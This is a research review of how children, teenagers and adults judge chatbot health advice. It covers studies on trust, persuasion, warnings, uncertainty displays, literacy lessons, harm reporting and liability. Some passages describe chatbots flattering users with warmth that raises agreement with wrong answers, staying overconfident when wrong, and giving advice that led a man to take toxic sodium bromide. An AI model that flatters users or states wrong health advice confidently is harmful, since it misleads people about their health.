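Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, came closest to testing this. In their workshops, 115 American students aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. When a grading model rated a student's instructions as vague or incoherent, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply, without telling the student, so that it still read well but contained an important error. The published results describe how the students designed their chatbots and explained trust, but not how often they believed the errors. The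 workshops also taught students about AI mistakes, so the participants had more reason to be suspicious than a teenager using a chatbot at home.

The students chose how confident the chatbots they designed should sound, on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.68 in the youngest group, 2.62 among those aged 10 to 13 and 2.29 among those aged 14 to 18. The oldest group also designed chatbots that were more open about their limits. Younger children may therefore take a confident tone as a sign of reliability, which would make them easier to mislead.

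But some of them clearly knew that a chatbot can sound sure and be wrong. Of the 34 hobby chatbots built by the middle group, 10 were designed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student turned the confidence "way up" on a chatbot like this but set it to medium on one for schoolwork. The age groups attended different kinds of workshop, so Ozturk and colleagues don't attribute the differences to age alone.

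Teenagers who notice a wrong answer don't necessarily stop trusting the chatbot. The Chinese middle-school students interviewed for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) had seen invented facts and faulty logic in chatbots' answers, but most kept using the chatbot, and many blamed the way they had asked the question. After a run of bad answers, they tended to ask fewer questions of that kind, so they learned something about its limits. Jones and colleagues found that adults can be just as forgiving.

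### Judging websites and health messages

Epistemic vigilance is the ability to judge whether to believe a source or claim. *How do adolescents identify online misinformation?* (Reynolds, 2025) describes a test of this ability by Pip Brown and Michaela Gummerum, who recruited 375 people from schools, colleges and universities in England. According to Simply Psychology's *Adolescents’ epistemic vigilance towards online sources*, 153 of them were aged 11 to 16 and 222 were aged 16 to 20.

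Each participant saw two pairs of realistic websites on subjects such as octopus intelligence and antibiotic resistance. One site in each pair was accurate, and the other had either spelling mistakes or factual errors. Participants answered questions based on what they had read, and their answers showed which site they trusted. They then tried to click on the errors and explained their choices.

When the inaccurate site contained factual errors, older teenagers were better than younger ones at trusting the accurate site. When it contained spelling mistakes, the two groups did about equally well. Chatbots rarely make spelling mistakes, so younger teenagers using them would lose the one clue that they used as well as older teenagers did. Most participants found at least one error, but together they found fewer than half. Those who found more errors were also better at choosing the accurate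 site.

More than 60% of participants didn't mention accuracy when they explained their choices. They were much more likely to mention the layout, the colours or how easy the site was to read, and some claimed to recognise a site that the researchers had invented. These habits would be little help with a chatbot, which presents right and wrong answers in the same clean format.

Some of the age difference may come from education, because the older group included university students, who have usually done well at school. The experiment also had no participants over 20, so it can't show whether teenagers are less vigilant than adults in general.

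Burgelman (2022), in *41% of teenagers can't tell the difference between true and fake online*, reports a study in which Radomír Masaryk's team asked 300 secondary school students aged 16 to 19 to rate short messages about the health benefits of fruit and vegetables. Of these students, 48% trusted a plainly written true message more than a fake one, 41% trusted them equally and 11% trusted the true one less.

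The 41% sounds worse than it is. If students had to choose the true message from their own ratings, and tossed a coin when the ratings were equal, they would be right about 69% of the time:

0.48 + 0.41 / 2 ≈ 0.69.

The same calculation gave 54% for the adults who judged AI medical answers in Shekar and colleagues' experiment. This doesn't mean teenagers are better judges than adults, because the fake message was obviously false, while many of the "low accuracy" medical answers were partly right. Equal ratings can also have different causes. For example, a student who distrusts every health claim online would rate both messages low. There were also only seven messages, and five seem to have been true ones with changes such as grammar mistakes or bold type. Only one was fake, so a different fake message could have given quite different results.

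Neither study tested a chatbot, and it is unclear whether one would mislead young people more or less than a website does. A chatbot might be harder to resist because it can answer objections and fit its argument to the reader's question. The English students could also compare two sources, while a chatbot normally gives one answer. On the other hand, a teenager can question a chatbot, and Jones and colleagues found some signs that wrong answers become less convincing when they have to be defended.

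### Mental health advice with and without a label

In *AI aversion?*, Brandtzaeg and Skjuve (2026) tested how 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21 judged mental health advice from ChatGPT. The researchers took 36 real questions from ung.no, a government-funded website where young people can ask health professionals for advice. Each participant read two of the questions, each with one answer from a professional and one from ChatGPT (GPT-4). The researchers randomly chose which participants were told who wrote the answers. Participants could recommend either answer or both.

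| Whose answers they recommended overall | Author hidden | Author named |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's | 39% | 24% |
| Both | 34% | 31% |
| Health professionals' | 27% | 46% |

When participants didn't know who wrote each answer, they rated ChatGPT's answers higher than the professionals' for relevance, clarity, usefulness and making the person feel heard. When they did know, they rated the professionals' answers higher for making the person feel heard, and the other three ratings showed no clear difference.

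The label seems to have changed how people read the same text. When ChatGPT was named as the author, 19% complained that its answers were too general, compared with 7% when the author was hidden. Complaints that the answers were cold or too factual rose from 8% to 16%.

The study shows which advice young people liked, but not whether they could recognise bad advice, because nobody assessed the quality of the answers. The researchers also left out upsetting subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. Professionals at ung.no are not allowed to recommend treatment, so ChatGPT may have seemed more useful partly because it could give more concrete advice.

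Adults in the studies by Shekar and colleagues and Landrum and colleagues reacted to unlabelled and labelled advice in much the same way, so there is no sign here that 17- to 21-year-olds are unusually impressed by a chatbot. People who open ChatGPT know they are talking to a machine, as in the labelled condition, but they have also chosen to ask it, so they may trust it more than the average participant did.

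### Young children and machines that make mistakes

Studies with younger children have used robots and voice assistants that give poor answers. They test selective trust, which means relying more on a source that has been right than on one that has been wrong.

In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, Li and Yow (2024) studied 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5. Each child watched a robot or an adult name familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly, and then heard the same speaker name unfamiliar ones. The children trusted accurate robots about as much as accurate people. When the speaker had been wrong, the older children trusted humans and robots about equally, while the younger ones trusted humans more.

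Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, tested 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults with a word-guessing game. The children were more sceptical than the adults. This is the most direct comparison between children and adults, and it goes against the idea that children simply believe machines.

A child can easily notice when a robot gives the wrong name for a ball, but mistakes in reasoning seem harder for them to spot. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* reports that children aged 4 to 6 trusted a voice assistant's scientific explanations more than another child's, even when the explanation was circular and only repeated what it was supposed to explain. A false answer about health is more like a circular explanation than a misnamed ball, because it can sound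 complete without giving the child anything familiar to check it against.

Children may also keep trusting a confident source for longer than adults do after it has been wrong. Adults who learn that a confident person has been wrong tend to trust a more cautious person instead, but children aged 5 and 6 don't seem to.

Other results suggest that children become more careful as they grow up. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* reports that, in one experiment, older children favoured humans more than younger children did. In *Age Related Differences in Children’s Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, Bakhtiari and Girouard asked children aged 7 to 14 to spot errors in statements from adults, doctors and chatbots, and younger children spotted fewer. But the errors seem to have been grammatical, so the test may have measured reading skill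 as much as vigilance. The researchers had also collected only 149 of a planned 288 responses.

A 15-year-old asking about medicine is in a very different position from a 5-year-old playing with a robot. These studies show that scepticism about machines starts early, but they don't show how well it protects young people from false health claims that sound plausible.

### Do the youngest adults change their minds more?

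If young people were much easier to persuade, we might expect 19-year-olds to change their views more than 60-year-olds. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this difference in an experiment with 616 UK adults aged 19 to 80. Participants rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views instead. Some versions of the chatbot were given a position to defend but were not told to persuade.

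The chatbot that said feminism had not gone far enough moved people's views by 9.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the one that said it had gone too far moved them by 3.8 points. There was no significant difference by age.

The experiment could still have missed quite a large difference. The standard error of the 9.6-point effect, a measure of its uncertainty, was 1.6 points. If we split the sample into a younger and an older half, the standard error of the difference between them would be about twice that:

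2 × 1.6 = 3.2 points.

A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, so a gap of up to about 6 points between the halves could have been statistically insignificant. The study also covered only one political subject, on which young adults may already have had firm views.

The UK political experiments also provide weak, indirect evidence on whether age affects persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues weighted their sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education, their main results hardly changed. If persuasion varied greatly with age, weighting would probably have changed the averages, provided the sample's ages were far from the population's. We can't conclude anything about minors from this.

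Trust in medical advice may not depend much on adults' age either. In *But it sounded confident*, people judged accurate and inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot. They mostly agreed with the accurate advice, but their response to the inaccurate advice varied widely between scenarios. There was no sign that age influenced their trust.

### Less knowledge, but perhaps more scepticism

The best reason to expect teenagers to be easier to mislead is that they know less about health. Adults in Jones and colleagues' experiments were best protected when they already knew the right answer, and teenagers probably have fewer correct medical beliefs. They have also had less time to learn from experience, for example that most headaches pass or that quick weight-loss plans rarely last.

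Young people may make up for some of this by being more sceptical. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) showed 1,485 US adults a simulated chatbot's answers about health, medication, travel, careers and cooking. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system less than older participants did and rated its answers as less accurate. But every age group, including the youngest, rated answers as more accurate when they heard them in a human-like voice as well as reading them.

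Earlier research on other machines is mixed. Cohn and colleagues cite a study in which people aged 13 to 24 trusted voice assistants more than people aged 40 to 60 did, and another in which younger adults lost more trust than older ones when a self-driving car failed. The difference may also be due to generation rather than age. Today's 20-year-olds grew up with the internet and may remain sceptical at 50.

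Some minors are sceptical too. *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot* reports that both parents and young people in families dealing with long-term childhood rheumatic conditions doubted ChatGPT's accuracy on health. One young person who hadn't used it said, "I wouldn't trust the information to be accurate". But these families have more experience of doctors than most, and a chatbot can't mislead teenagers who never use it.

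However, people can be sceptical in general without being good at telling right answers from wrong ones. To show that young adults were harder to mislead, Cohn and colleagues would have needed to find that this group lowered its ratings mainly for wrong answers.

Familiarity with technology may not help children much either. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) asked 37 children aged 6 to 10 and 49 adults aged 18 to 34 whether texts and pictures came from a person or an AI. The children were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the adults 59%. Children who used more technology at home did worse. With so few children, this is only weak evidence, and recognising AI-generated content is different from recognising a false claim.

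Lower vigilance seems more likely in younger teenagers than in people aged 18 to 21. The website experiment found a difference within adolescence, while the studies of adults give little reason to think that the youngest adults are easier to fool. We can only guess how a 13-year-old would compare with a 40-year-old on an unfamiliar medical question, because the adult may not know the answer either.

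### Susceptibility and exposure

Susceptibility is how likely someone is to believe a wrong answer once they have read it. Exposure is how often they meet wrong answers, and it matters more when nobody else is there to correct them. The number of false beliefs that last depends on both:

lasting false beliefs = questions asked × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers believed × share of false beliefs never corrected.

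In this invented example, a teenager and an adult are equally susceptible:

| | Adult | Teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions asked in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Share answered wrongly | 10% | 10% |
| Share of wrong answers believed | 80% | 80% |
| Share of false beliefs never corrected | 50% | 75% |
| Lasting false beliefs in a year | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The teenager ends up with three times as many lasting false beliefs as the adult. To match the adult, the teenager would have to believe only about 27% of the wrong answers instead of 80%.

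Surveys support parts of this picture. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for health, and most of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one. But there is no comparable figure for adults, who may be just as private. Use also rises with age among young people, so 12- to 14-year-olds, who may be the most susceptible, ask less than 18- to 21-year-olds.

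Teenagers may also get wrong answers more often than adults. Adults in the Oxford trial often left important symptoms out of their first message, and a teenager with less medical vocabulary might leave out more. Some advice that would be right for an adult, such as a low-calorie diet, is wrong for someone who is still growing. An experiment that gave teenagers and adults the same wrong answers would measure susceptibility but miss these differences in exposure.

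## What reduces misplaced trust in chatbot health advice?

Few measures reliably make people doubt a chatbot's wrong answers without making them doubt its right ones. General warnings have mostly failed, and a short text about ChatGPT's limits made older pupils reject more good advice. A two-hour workshop did better, improving how pupils aged about 13 to 15 judged a chatbot's answers to science questions. Links to sources can help, but only if people open them. None of these experiments tested whether minors got better at rejecting wrong health advice. Making the answers more accurate would protect even people who never check them, but that depends on companies and governments rather than users.

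### When people can check an answer

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested how much it helps to check a chatbot's answers elsewhere. The 199 participants, aged 19 to 78, each answered six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as forests and investment, none of them about health. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to every question, and half of its suggestions were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy and could use a search button, other chatbots or any website. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

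Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who generally trusted chatbots looked elsewhere less often and were more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

People who opened more websites did not get more answers right. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the chatbot's answer, which they saw first, and accepted it once a single source agreed. But the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, so a web search probably works better for ordinary facts.

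People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and the researchers recommend this as a way to check. But the same people did no better on questions where they used more AI pages than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who asks a second chatbot rather than from the second answer.

The table shows how people's attitudes related to their chance of choosing the right answer.

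| Participants who… | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| trusted chatbots more | Did better | Did worse |
| felt more familiar with the topic | Did better | Did worse |
| thought the question was hard for a chatbot | Did worse | Did better |
| knew more about chatbots | No clear difference | Did better |

Trusting the chatbot helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, while doubting it had the opposite effect. Only knowledge of chatbots seemed to help with wrong answers without a clear downside. The researchers measured this knowledge by asking people how familiar they were with seven topics related to AI, so the measure may partly reflect education or general curiosity.

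Some participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth nudges people towards the chatbot when they are uncertain. The odds of agreeing with a right answer also rose, by a factor of about 1.9, though this fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more inclined to agree whether the answer is right or wrong.

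Warmth also did not clearly lower people's accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, perhaps because many of those swayed would otherwise have picked a different wrong option. People would probably agree less often with a less warm chatbot, whether its answers were good or bad.

### Lessons for teenagers

Schools could teach pupils about chatbots, if knowing about them helps. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with 116 pupils at a French middle school, typically aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then practised judging answers, improving prompts and asking follow-up questions. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. A control group solved the same kind of problems without attending the workshop.

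Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out important details, which made a vague or incomplete answer likely, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
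| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their ratings differed more between answers to complete and incomplete prompts, so they seem to have become more selective rather than just more suspicious. Most of this would not have shown up in attitude questionnaires, because pupils' stated attitudes to AI hardly changed and did not predict how well they did.

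The evidence is still weak. Classes were assigned to the workshop by timetable, not at random, so the groups may have differed in science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against other sources or recognise flattery, skills that are probably more useful for health questions than writing a good prompt. Better prompts could still help, since adults in the Oxford trial often left out symptoms the chatbot needed.

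A much shorter lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong advice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, studied 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 or 19. About half spent around four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely. The rest read only a general introduction. All then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong for four of them.

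Pupils who read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 36.8% of the right advice, nearly twice the control group's 19.1%.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If w is the share of wrong answers, then for every 100 answers the text prevents about 7.2 × w mistakes and causes about 17.7 × (1 − w). The two are equal when

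7.2 × w = 17.7 × (1 − w), which gives w ≈ 0.71.

By these figures, the text reduces the total number of mistakes only if the chatbot is wrong more than 71% of the time. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, then for every 100 answers the text prevents less than one false belief and makes people reject about 16 pieces of good advice. Believing a wrong answer about a medicine can be much worse than ignoring a right one, but at that error rate it would have to be about 22 times as bad to justify the text.

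These numbers are very rough because they come from only 36 pupils. The reasoning applies more widely, though, because general doubt does more harm as chatbots become more accurate. It also fits two image classification experiments described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, in which AI advice got steadily worse. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it.

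### Which questions to ask

People could also learn to avoid asking chatbots certain questions. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested this with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had not been to university. Participants, whose average age was 47, were randomly assigned to see a short animation, a set of images with similar messages, or neither. They then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various health questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

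For riskier questions, such as whether to see a doctor about some symptoms, the average was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. For safer questions, such as what a blood test measures, it was about 3.9 in all three groups. People therefore became more cautious about the riskier questions, as the researchers intended, but not about the safer ones, even though their overall trust in ChatGPT fell.

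The trial measured what people intended to do just after they had learned which questions were riskier. It did not test whether they could recognise a wrong answer, and even a seemingly safe question can get one. For example, a 15-year-old who asks for a weight-loss menu may think they are asking for general information.

Using an accurate chatbot does not seem to train people's judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that a chatbot corrected people's false beliefs during conversations, but their accuracy without its help fell over the four-week study. Accuracy before each session also fell, though more slowly, so boredom or tiredness may explain some of the decline.

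### Warnings and presentation

The cheapest measure for a company is a notice saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. In 2023, German researchers tested a more specific notice with 508 adults, whose average age was 50. All of them read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and about half first saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and possibly of poor quality.

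The notice had no clear effect on how trustworthy the chatbot seemed or how credible people found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum set in advance as meaningful. Many people may not have taken the notice in, since 55% failed a question about it afterwards. Excluding them did not change the result.

All the answers in this experiment were correct, so a fall in trust would have been harmful. A good warning would lower trust in wrong answers but not in correct ones. Liao and Sundar tested whether a warning cue lowered trust in false health claims and found that it had little effect.

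Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google plays down the safety warnings on its AI-generated medical advice. Google could easily make the warnings more prominent, but the two experiments suggest that this alone would achieve little.

In a second German experiment, 1,059 adults with an average age of 47 read the same sunscreen information from either a chatbot or a human scientist. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7). The text appeared either gradually, with typing indicators, or all at once. Gradual text seemed more objective, trustworthy and credible, whether it came from the chatbot or the scientist. The researchers had expected it to seem less objective, because it feels more human.

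A company could therefore lower trust a little by showing each reply all at once. There is no evidence that this would help people tell good answers from bad, since every version gave the same correct information.

Shorter answers have a similar drawback. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were less confident in answers with short explanations, but about equally bad at spotting the wrong ones. A shorter health answer is also more likely to leave out something the reader needs, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' tests.

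### Showing uncertainty

A fixed notice appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. A confidence score could, if it were lower for the wrong answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people a chatbot's answers to eight difficult medical questions, four of them answered wrongly. Participants saw one of four displays:

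- no information about uncertainty
- one score for the whole answer
- a score for each step of the reasoning
- red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

Neither the scores nor the shading reliably made people more accurate. The shaded words made people agree with the chatbot more often. The other two displays did not raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step were also less likely to search the web or open the links provided. Perhaps the detailed display made it look as if someone had already checked the answer.

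Models' confidence scores may themselves contribute to misplaced trust. Villavicencio and colleagues, who used common methods of estimating uncertainty, note that models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues got better results when people's confidence matched the model's, but only in a simulation.

Expressing uncertainty in plain words may reduce misplaced trust more than using numbers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers that contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". Villavicencio and colleagues note that the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. A chatbot would also have to use the phrase in its wrong answers, but most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected contained no hedge.

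### Links to sources

Sources have reduced misplaced trust better than explanations have. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources made them more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones.

Checking a chatbot's sources can help people catch its mistakes. In a small study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. On 11 occasions, someone reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and on seven of these they had checked its sources. One person had accepted a wrong answer about grains of rice on a Go board, then found from the sources that ChatGPT had the wrong board size. However, on four of the 30 occasions when people looked at sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's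 wrong answer.

Sources also tended to make people more confident, unless the links were broken or irrelevant. This could increase misplaced trust among readers who take a list of links as proof without opening any. Two thirds of the adults in Degachi and colleagues' experiment opened none of the links.

Even showing the source beside the answer may not be enough to prevent misplaced trust. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 338 college students and 563 online workers. Each person saw a hospital's discharge instructions next to an AI-written version, which was either faithful to the original or had important medical details changed in three places. Some versions had key passages in bold.

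People trusted the faithful versions more than the altered ones, so they did notice some difference. The bold type made no clear difference. The gap in trust between faithful and altered versions was smaller among people who said they habitually relied on AI. Ahmed and colleagues measured this habit but did not vary it experimentally, so the reason for the smaller gap is uncertain. Heavy use may weaken people's judgement, or people who read less carefully may use AI more.

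### What companies can change in the answers

In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should make answers reliable before the public sees them, because most people are poorly equipped to judge medical content. They recommend that chatbots treat health questions as a separate, higher-risk category and answer them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted.

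In Wu and colleagues' tests, the tools that search medical sources made the fewest severe errors, which is some evidence that relying on such sources helps. These tools also differ from ordinary chatbots in other ways, so the sources may not be the whole reason. A strict rule that chatbots answer only from vetted sources would also leave them unable to answer questions that no such source covers.

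Changing a chatbot's instructions or training can also target falsehoods more directly than a warning does. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories much more than its arguments against them. Rewarding accuracy as well as warmth during training might limit sycophancy.

Chatbots failed far fewer of Mock and colleagues' safety checks when they had instructions for talking to a teenager. A company can add such instructions only if it knows or can estimate the user's age. Mistakes about age leave some teenagers without the protection and may give some adults needlessly restricted answers.

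Safety checks like these cover more than accuracy, so a chatbot can pass many of them by sending a teenager to a doctor or refusing to help with drug use, and still be wrong about how a medicine works. Age checks and parental controls can limit which subjects a teenager discusses with a chatbot, but they don't make the remaining answers more accurate.

### What parents and doctors can do

Parents and doctors can correct a chatbot's mistake only if they hear about it. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT because he wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. He then replaced his table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, which is toxic, and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to explain. They never saw the conversation, so they could not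 be certain what advice he had received.

Doctors might find out sooner that patients are relying on chatbot advice if they routinely asked, as they do about vitamins and herbal remedies. A disapproving tone could discourage teenagers from answering, since many of them like chatbots for seeming nonjudgmental. A parent could ask to look at a chatbot's answer together and compare it with a health service's website. These ideas are sensible but untested. They would at least give teenagers feedback on particular answers, which is more useful than a general warning.

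### Reporting harm

Most harm from chatbot advice leaves no public record. DeVerna and colleagues contrast this with medicines, where doctors and patients can report side effects and a regulator can look for patterns. If a chatbot gave the same dangerous answer to 100 people, who then went to 80 different hospitals, most of the hospitals would see one strange case, and only someone with all the reports could see that the cases had the same cause.

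DeVerna and colleagues propose giving people the right to obtain records of their health conversations with chatbots, so they can show them to a doctor. An outside body would collect and investigate reports of harm, and companies would have to send it the worrying conversations their systems flag. Independent researchers would also get continuing access to the chatbots people actually use, in every language the chatbots support. This access matters because a company that reports on itself also decides what counts as harm.

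A reporting system would still miss many cases. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation. Surveys can reach some of these people but can't establish whether the advice caused the harm. In a Canadian survey described in CTV News' *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources*, people who had followed AI health advice were five times as likely to report a bad effect on their health. They may have been sicker to begin with, or had fewer chances to see a doctor. Researchers who could read the conversations would at least know whether the advice was wrong.

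European experience suggests that giving researchers a legal right to data is not enough. The EU already requires very large online platforms to provide access, but DeVerna and colleagues say compliance has fallen well short of the law.

Privacy is a bigger problem for minors, and the proposals do not treat them separately. If parents could demand the record, some teenagers would probably stop asking chatbots about their health, including a few who have no one else to ask. A fair rule might give the record to the teenager, let them choose whether to show it to a doctor, and allow researchers to see only anonymous copies.

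### Labels, liability and the law

Some current rules concern where a text came from rather than whether it is true. The EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form. Platforms must label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. DeVerna and colleagues want similar rules for medical content everywhere. They also want social media platforms not to distribute AI-generated health posts widely until experts have vetted them.

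Labelling text as AI-written is most useful on social media, where readers may not realise that a machine wrote a post. Chatbot users already know they are reading a machine's answers. US rules require adverts for prescription drugs to state a drug's risks as well as its benefits. A similar rule for chatbots would deal with one-sided answers, which can mislead even when every sentence is true.

Liability would give companies a stronger reason to avoid errors. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It is unsettled whether this covers a chatbot's answers, since the user's question helps shape them. DeVerna and colleagues want Congress to remove any such immunity for harmful AI-generated health content. They would also extend the malpractice rules for doctors to chatbots that give medical guidance.

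A regional court in Munich took a step in this direction in May 2026, when it barred Google from repeating falsehoods about certain publishers that had appeared in its AI summaries. The court reasoned that the summaries are Google's own statements because they combine and rewrite material into new ones. It also rejected the argument that Google avoids responsibility by advising users to check the results.

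The ruling is preliminary and concerns damage to reputations rather than health. But a chatbot answering a medical question also rewrites its sources into new statements, so the same reasoning could apply. The experiments support rejecting the "please check" defence, since many people don't check and notices do little to change what they believe.

Liability could also have an unwanted effect. The safest course for a company might be to refuse health questions altogether, especially from minors.

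### Could restrictions lead young people to worse sources?

A teenager who can't get an answer from one chatbot may turn to another, and the alternatives differ greatly in quality. In Brewster and colleagues' tests with simulated teenagers in crisis, general assistants replied appropriately 83.3% of the time and companion chatbots only 22.2%. Suppose a new rule raised the figure for general assistants to 95% but drove some teenagers to companion chatbots. If x is the share who switch, the overall figure would be

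95 − 72.8 × x,

which falls below 83.3% once about 16% of them have switched. The 95% is invented, and nobody seems to know how many teenagers would switch. Applying the same rule to companion chatbots would remove much of the problem.

Adults in the Oxford trial did at least as well with search engines and trusted websites as with a chatbot. A teenager who switched from a chatbot to a national health service's website would probably lose little accuracy. A teenager who gave up the chatbot and asked nobody could lose more, since doing nothing scored worse than every AI system in Wu and colleagues' tests.

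The objection is therefore strongest against a blanket refusal to discuss health with minors. It applies much less to requirements for better sources, clearer statements of doubt or a record of harm, because the teenager still gets an answer. When a chatbot has to refuse, as with a request for a crash diet, it can explain why and name a specific place to get help.
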